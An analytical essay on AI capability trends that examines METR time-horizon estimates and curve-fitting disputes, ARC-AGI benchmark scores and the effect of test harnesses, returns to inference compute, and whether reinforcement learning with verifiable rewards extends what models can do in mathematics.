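A model with a 99% success rate per step completes a chain of 100 independent steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the chain 90% of the time, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step takes the model from usually failing to usually succeeding.

By the same arithmetic, a model's chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps if it is 99% accurate on each step, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes this horizon about ten times longer but hardly changes the score on a test of single steps. Scores on short tasks can therefore flatten near their maximum while the horizon keeps growing exponentially.

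Checking the work has the same effect as making fewer errors. An agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps, but catches and repairs nine out of ten, does as well as one with an error rate of 0.1%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much error accumulates in text such as code, where most dependencies are between nearby parts, and a lower limit for free-form writing, where distant parts depend on each other. In this theory, checking the output occasionally reduces the accumulated error, but the checker is assumed to be always right. Software tests come fairly close to that, but there are no comparable tests for novels.

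If errors struck at a constant rate, the chance of finishing a task of length t would be e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. It reaches 50% when λt is 0.693 and 80% when λt is 0.223, so the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, about a third. The figures METR published in 2025, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes for GPT-5, are lower than that:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
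|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. If a model could not do 16% of tasks at all, however short, and failed at a constant rate on the others, its 80% horizon would be 9% of its 50% horizon, which is what METR measured for Opus 4.5. Other mixtures would fit as well, but there is independent evidence that difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked how often all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way. If success depended only on how long a task takes humans, about 60% of these sets of attempts should have been unanimous, but 83% were. A model usually either can do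 a task or cannot, and chance plays a smaller part than the constant-rate formula assumes.

People who need dependable work saw less progress in 2025 than the headline 50% horizon suggests. Between OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, that horizon tripled, from 1 hour 32 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 20 to 27 minutes. But the period is short and the measurements are noisy, and METR finds very similar trends at both levels over the longer run.

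METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the method. The 99% horizon for Opus 4.5 can be estimated from existing results, but not very reliably. A constant failure rate would imply about four minutes, while extending the logistic curve through the model's two measured horizons gives seven seconds.

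### A curve that had already turned

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania disputed METR's exponential trend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens:

h(d) = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

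Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches but never passes, δ₁ sets how fast the curve rises, and δ₂ shifts it in time. The curve climbs fastest at its inflection point, where δ₁d + δ₂ is zero and the horizon is half the ceiling. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

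The ceiling can be estimated from that date. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, released on either side of it, had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. The fitted curve typically differed from the measured horizons by only about five minutes, so half the ceiling must be near 100 minutes and the ceiling itself between three and four hours.

A model had already exceeded this estimated ceiling before the paper came out. The newest model in the paper's data is GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025, but METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, on 19 December. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. In May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

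The sigmoid had nevertheless fitted the older data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But METR had fitted its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where a 20% miss counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes, and then scored both curves in minutes. Measured that way, a 20% miss is less than a minute for a model with a four-minute horizon and 24 minutes for one with a two-hour horizon. Squaring the errors makes the second miss count 900 times as much as the first, so a handful of models from 2025 largely determined which curve scored better. The sigmoid also had the advantage of three adjustable numbers, while METR's exponential had two.

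Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the curves is not fair, that they tested each curve on the data they had fitted it to, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

Their second model is more interesting, because it includes a reason for the flattening. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, each with its own sigmoid:

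h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term covers pretraining and ordinary post-training, and the reasoning term covers the extra training behind reasoning models. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points keeps growing roughly exponentially, though at a falling rate, until the last sigmoid passes its inflection point. A smooth trend could therefore come from a series of technologies, each taking over as gains from the previous one level off. They estimated that base models had reached their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026.

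The flattening is an assumption here, because any curve built from sigmoids must eventually level off. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't judge whether another breakthrough of the same size is coming. It therefore supports the new-methods claim more than it supports a slowdown. OpenAI's perplexity figures show little progress in pretraining up to late 2025, which fits the paper's account, but the renewed gains of 2026 don't fit a base term that has one inflection point and then levels off.

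The two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar projections until about July 2026, so the spring's results could not show which was more accurate, but they did show that both were too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster's review of her own predictions for 2026, calculates that METR's long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She had guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached five. Growth had been speeding up for some time. In *Old/New*, Poleg reports doubling times from METR's results file of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

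### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

The sigmoid's failure was not just bad luck. It can be written with a ceiling K, a growth rate r and a number A that fixes the starting point:

h(t) = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt))

While the horizon is far below the ceiling, A·e^(−rt) is much larger than 1, and the formula is very nearly (K/A)·e^(rt). The data then determine the ratio K/A but not the ceiling K. A curve with K and A both 100 times larger would pass through almost the same points.

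Suppose three curves start at one minute and initially double at the same rate. The first is a pure exponential, the second has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), and the third has a ceiling of 100,000 minutes (about ten months of full-time work).

| Initial doubling periods elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 min | Ceiling of 100,000 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 min | 31 min | 32 min |
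| 7 | 128 min | 114 min | 128 min |
| 10 | 1,024 min | 506 min | 1,014 min |
| 13 | 8,192 min | 891 min | 7,572 min |

After seven doubling periods, the curve with the low ceiling is only 11% behind the others, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. METR (2026), which announced a larger task set called Time Horizon 1.1 in January, puts the upper bound for Opus 4.5's horizon at 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old set. Nobody could tell the curves apart with measurements this imprecise until the horizon was about halfway to the lower ceiling.

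METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic trend. It sees no sign of slowing in the data, and without one, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings in the fitted curve. But a ceiling at three or four times the current horizon would have left almost no trace so far, so the good fit of METR's own exponential trend is only weak evidence against it.

### Alexander's 22%

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that this doesn't mean it will flatten just when someone analyses it. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for solar installations, but both trends continued. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they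 don't show how often such forecasts fail. Another of his examples, the airspeed record, did flatten. It rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, much as the relay model of Ge and colleagues would predict.

He thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. For people who don't claim to understand that, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the era of scaling from 2019, which gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

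The number follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. Let u be the fraction of its life that has passed, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Seven years have gone by, so the whole life is 7/u years. It is longer than t years whenever u is less than 7/t, which gives:

P(the trend survives to year t) = 7/t, for t of 7 or more

The trend has a 7/9 chance of surviving to year nine, and so a 22% chance of ending before then. It has an even chance of reaching year 14, so the median time remaining is seven years. Alexander says that it should last another seven years "on average", but the mean is infinite, because a few trends would last enormously long.

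The result depends heavily on the start date. Alexander's own rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. Growth on the ECI sped up around April 2024, two years before his post, and METR's doubling times shortened at roughly the same time. Counting from then, the chance of another change within two years is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. That change could be a further acceleration, so 50% isn't the probability of a plateau, but it does mean the 22% offers little reassurance. The rule would also have given some support to earlier sceptics. When Marcus published his article about the wall in March 2022, the trend was three years old, so the formula would have given a 40% chance of it ending within two years.

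Lindy's Law is based only on the age of the trend, but we also know that developers have sustained the trend with fast-growing amounts of computing power, and we can estimate how much longer they can afford to do so. Alexander reports that forecasters who study these inputs expect scaling to continue at the current rate for another few years. Their forecast seems a better starting point than Lindy's Law because it takes this evidence into account.

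It is also unclear what seven more years of growth would look like on METR's chart. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach about 33 years of full-time work if it doubled every seven months, and nearly 17,000 years if it doubled every four. METR cannot pay people to do tasks that long and time them, so it may well become unable to measure the horizon before the trend ends.

### How solid the horizons are

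METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together, and inferred the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data.

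The curve relating task length to difficulty was close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on groups of tasks that they had held back. Their estimates beat those of the standard method on all 12 measures they tried.

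Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models. The finding therefore weakens any conclusion drawn from the growth of horizons in 2023 and 2024, but barely affects recent figures. It also doesn't challenge the exponential growth, because the method doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons and so could not have produced the trend by itself.

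The same problem could arise with longer tasks. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should stay on the line. If week-long tasks turned out to be hardly any harder for AI than day-long ones, the horizon would rise sharply. If they were far harder, it would stall even though models were improving as fast as before, so a plateau on METR's chart would not be enough to show that ability had levelled off.

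The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, the ones that now matter most. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in November how much this uncertainty matters. METR averages only successful attempts, so people who try for a day and give up don't lengthen the recorded time. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

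The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long shifts the line up without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Recent horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR reports.

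Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models were failing too few. This made it hard to tell from the chart whether the curve was bending.

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations or of an existing project, and have a result that a program can score. METR's researchers found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expect horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that needed two to four hours. This is why Naam argues, in *The Most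 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the rest of the title, they write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

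Two weeks earlier, METR had reported something similar from inside one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case. Still, both reports count against the claim that progress had slowed by late 2026.

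The November update also included more open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. In one, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been wary of claims about rapid AI progress, told MIT Technology Review that this did not surprise him.

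These results fit the gap claim, and they concern the kind of judgment that is hard to teach through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But they are only first measurements on two tasks. GPT-4 would have failed nearly all of METR's eight-hour software tasks in 2023, yet by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of completing a task of that length. Later models' results on the same judgment tasks will show whether judgment improves similarly.

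## The ARC-AGI puzzle tests

François Chollet's puzzles have a longer record than METR's judgment tasks. Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published them in 2019 to test a skill he thought deep learning lacked. This makes him one of the few people making the gap claim who named the missing skill in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions of the puzzles.

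### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can build the skill in or produce it with enough practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks are from those it has seen. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, they would score the same on a test of play. Chollet's measure would rate the first far higher.

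ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It compares models with untrained members of the public, so a model that passes has caught up with ordinary people at one kind of learning. Passing doesn't show that the model can match the best people in any field.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one published puzzle, the first grid is three cells by three and the second is nine by nine. The large grid contains a copy of the small one wherever the small one has a coloured cell, and a blank block wherever it has a blank cell. Seeing this takes no special knowledge, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but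 its puzzles combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, gives average human solving times of about 30 seconds for the first test and 300 for the second.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, a player's account of the preview, describes a game called LS20. The player moves through a maze to a target square, but must first match the target's colour, shape and rotation. The player must also arrive before running out of energy. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

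### Three launches and three climbs

The best entry in the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written rules. Larger language models did not help much. The Decoder reported that when Chollet launched a million-dollar prize in 2024, he said systems such as GPT-4o essentially memorised patterns and failed on anything new. He also said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

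That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. ARC Prize first estimated the cost at about $20 a puzzle and later at about $200. With 172 times as much computing, o3 reached 87.5%, above the 85% required for the prize, although it did not qualify.

Chollet had been right about pretraining alone. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, base models without reasoning still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. But systems built on language models made progress within months, so it was wrong to conclude that they would stay stuck.

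ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and the same pattern took 16 months.

| Test | Launch | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's memory features | – | – | 99.9% (September 2026) |

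When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, it said the test pointed to the gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations". GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% three months later. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto called the 7.8% scandalously bad by human standards and scandalously good by those of other models, and noted that the trend line would reach the top by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's memory features. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100%. If that run also used the memory features, the gain over GPT-6 Astra's comparable score is 0.1 percentage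 points.

The scoring formula makes this climb look more sudden than it was. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result:

level score = (human moves / model moves)², with the ratio capped at 1.15

A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. Official runs stop when the model has taken five times as many moves, which would score 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third, so a model that plays two levels as well as a person and then gets stuck scores 20%. One that gets stuck on the first level scores nothing, however close it came to finishing. Scores therefore stay near zero until models can finish the early levels, and then rise steeply.

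The human score of 100% means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but an average well below 100% is plausible given the squared penalty and the zeros for unfinished levels.

### What raised the scores

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes most of the progress on the first two tests to reasoning models, which are trained with rewards and use extra computation on each puzzle. It argues that this approach works where the base model knows enough about a subject and a program can check the answers exactly. Grid puzzles meet both conditions.

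Searching over candidate answers also raised scores. In late 2025 the company Poetiq scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 by having Gemini 3 Pro write a program for each puzzle, test it on the examples, revise it and try again. This cost $30 a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field. Search can solve some puzzles even without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a purely symbolic program that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combining it with the winning neural system of 2025, which had scored 24%, brought the score to about 32%.

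Models may also have improved by training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, given grids of bare numbers and no mention of ARC, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much that helped, since people have been posting the puzzles and their solutions online since 2019.

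Opus 5 raises the same question about ARC-AGI-3, because Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 scores with its scores on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 clearly beat Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with it on Witness, and it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that genre of puzzle. One private test can't establish whether it was, but it is a reason to attribute part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores to practice at the format.

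### What the harness changes

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped solve open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. It found two causes, reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time from its visible notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so this limit left room for at most about 42 screens, but some levels take a person 50 moves.

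When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the unpublished games, which are harder. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, if the settings and costs are reported, but ruled out harnesses made for the test.

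ARC Prize now reports both kinds of run. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra on 55 unpublished games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

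TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with the memory features and no reasoning effort, beat its own best standard score by 34 points. TNW also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. That is still a very large gain in two months, and better memory in the harness cannot explain it.

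Some of the models' apparent inability to learn in March was therefore a lack of memory, which the companies' own products had already addressed. Even with memory, though, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. A harness can also help with one game but not another. With a harness that researchers had built while looking at a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, but this is hard to interpret because the harness may be better in general or may just suit these games.

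With the memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that could finish the games would need many more moves than people. The best run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for each game a human tester attempted. The score also does not adjust for Astra's training, although Chollet's original definition of intelligence takes prior knowledge and experience into account.

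### How far extra inference-time compute goes

Astra's standard scores show diminishing returns to reasoning effort. Going from medium to high added 16 points, and the next two steps added 4.5 and 3.4. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off like this as thinking time grows. Yet the maximum setting cost about half as much as medium, probably because better play needed fewer moves.

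Whether that holds elsewhere depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models could submit unlimited answers, and a problem counted as solved if any answer was right. Because the budget increases differed so much, the last column shows each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

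| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
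| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench shows little gain in the third column only because the budget hardly grew. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit, as were all ten models in a separate set of hacking exercises that allowed up to 50 million tokens. HealthBench scores levelled off before the models had used up the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

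On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. The point where one model levels off therefore doesn't predict where the next will, and a test with a small fixed budget can hide progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues also found that repeated attempts raised scores on all five benchmarks, but that telling the model whether each answer was right made a significant difference on only two. Outside a test, someone has to provide that feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it, and on SWE-Bench Pro they added 16 and 13.

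### Whether the goalposts moved

During the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, the project team wrote, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agreed that success on the test didn't prove AGI, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He also felt vindicated because Astra had kept track of the games in its own compact symbolic notation, though he said nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust that ability was.

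Critics reply that ARC Prize changes the standard whenever a model does well. ARC Prize admits this in one sense, since the paper calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". But it has not contradicted itself, because treating failure on a test that ordinary people pass as proof that a model is not AGI doesn't commit it to treating a pass as proof that one is. In the weeks after ARC-AGI-3 launched, it also made at least two scoring changes that helped the models. It began comparing them with a more typical human player instead of the second-best of ten, and giving some extra credit for finishing a level in fewer moves than that player.

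The critics have a stronger case about what a low score at launch can show. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, says that every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers look for tasks that current models fail, models will score badly on the day of release. A low score then shows that such tasks exist, but not that the weakness will last, and so far each weakness has lasted for less time than the one before.

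ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, as themes for its next benchmark. The foundation and its critics should both expect a low first score, so that score won't show which side is right. If the foundation has found a deep gap in what models can do, scores should stay low through several generations of models, as they did for five years with ARC-AGI-1, and rise only when someone develops a new kind of system. If the critics are right, ordinary progress should bring models to top scores within about a year. Most people can finish a small puzzle game, but few produce original inventions on request. If untrained people also do badly on the new test, a model's low score will no longer show that it lacks something ordinary people have.

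## Mathematics

A few people produce original mathematics, and since May 2026 AI systems have too. Developers had good reason to expect fast progress in mathematics, because a program can check many of the answers, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### How the training works

The developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems with known answers. The model generates many separate solutions to each problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

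The size of the push depends on how unusual a success was. In a simple version:

push = reward − average reward of all solutions to that problem

Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of its tries at some problem, and one of its 100 solutions is right. The average reward is 0.01, so the right solution gets a push of +0.99 and each wrong one gets −0.01. If all 100 are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. The chance of at least one success is:

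1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Training on the successful tries can then make the model more likely to succeed on the first try. If each round of training tripled the odds of success, the success rate on a single try would rise from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45% and, after five rounds, 71%, which is higher than the original rate for 100 tries.

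This would be of little use if the model only memorised its solutions. Developers hope that the habits that lead to correct solutions, such as checking a result a second way, will also help with new problems. Nobody has to demonstrate those habits, so the ceiling in the imitation argument doesn't apply. But the procedure can only reward a solution that the model has found at least once by itself.

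### Whether it adds ability

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University based an objection on that limitation. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared open-weight base models with the same models after this kind of reinforcement learning. The researchers gave both versions up to hundreds of tries at each problem in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded.

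A made-up test with two problems shows why the number of tries matters:

| Model | Success per try, problem A | Success per try, problem B | Score with 1 try | Score with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Training has nearly doubled the first-try score, but the model can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained versions solved more problems on the first try, but the base models caught up as the number of tries grew and eventually solved more. The base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. The researchers concluded that the training had made the models better at using abilities they already had, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's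 solutions, did extend that range.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in June 2025 that counting only final answers overstates the base model's ability, because it can reach the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME, an American school competition that researchers often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. On recent AIME problems, the trained model then stayed ahead of the base model however many tries each had. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems by hand. They found at least one sound solution to most of those problems, so luck explains only part of their result.

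A month earlier, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia had argued in *ProRL* that most such experiments stop too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every try. It improved least where the starting model was already strong, including on some of the mathematics.

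In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue published a better-controlled experiment. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning extended the range of problems the models could solve when the training problems were slightly harder than those they could already do. It added little when the models could already do the training problems, and it failed when the problems were much too hard.

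These results are compatible. Short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while longer training on problems at the limit of its ability can extend that ability. However, the models were all small by commercial standards, and no company has published such a comparison for a leading model.

The distinction also matters less for long proofs, where gains on each step compound. If training raises a model's success rate from 50% to 90% on each step of a 20-step proof, its chance of completing the proof rises from about one in a million to 12%, although it has learned no new steps. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so a base model would eventually write any proof, and saying that it "could already" prove something has to mean that it could do so within a feasible number of tries.

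### Contests, a false claim and a finished benchmark

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. That was the minimum score for a gold medal, which about one contestant in nine won. Both models worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and neither solved the sixth problem. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its solutions, so its score was unofficial.

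The mathematician Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, cautioned at the time that results depend on the format. A team of students that could work on each problem for days, or submit only its best attempt, would do far better than the same team under contest rules. The companies had not disclosed all their methods. Contest problems also differ from research problems because somebody already knows that a short solution exists.

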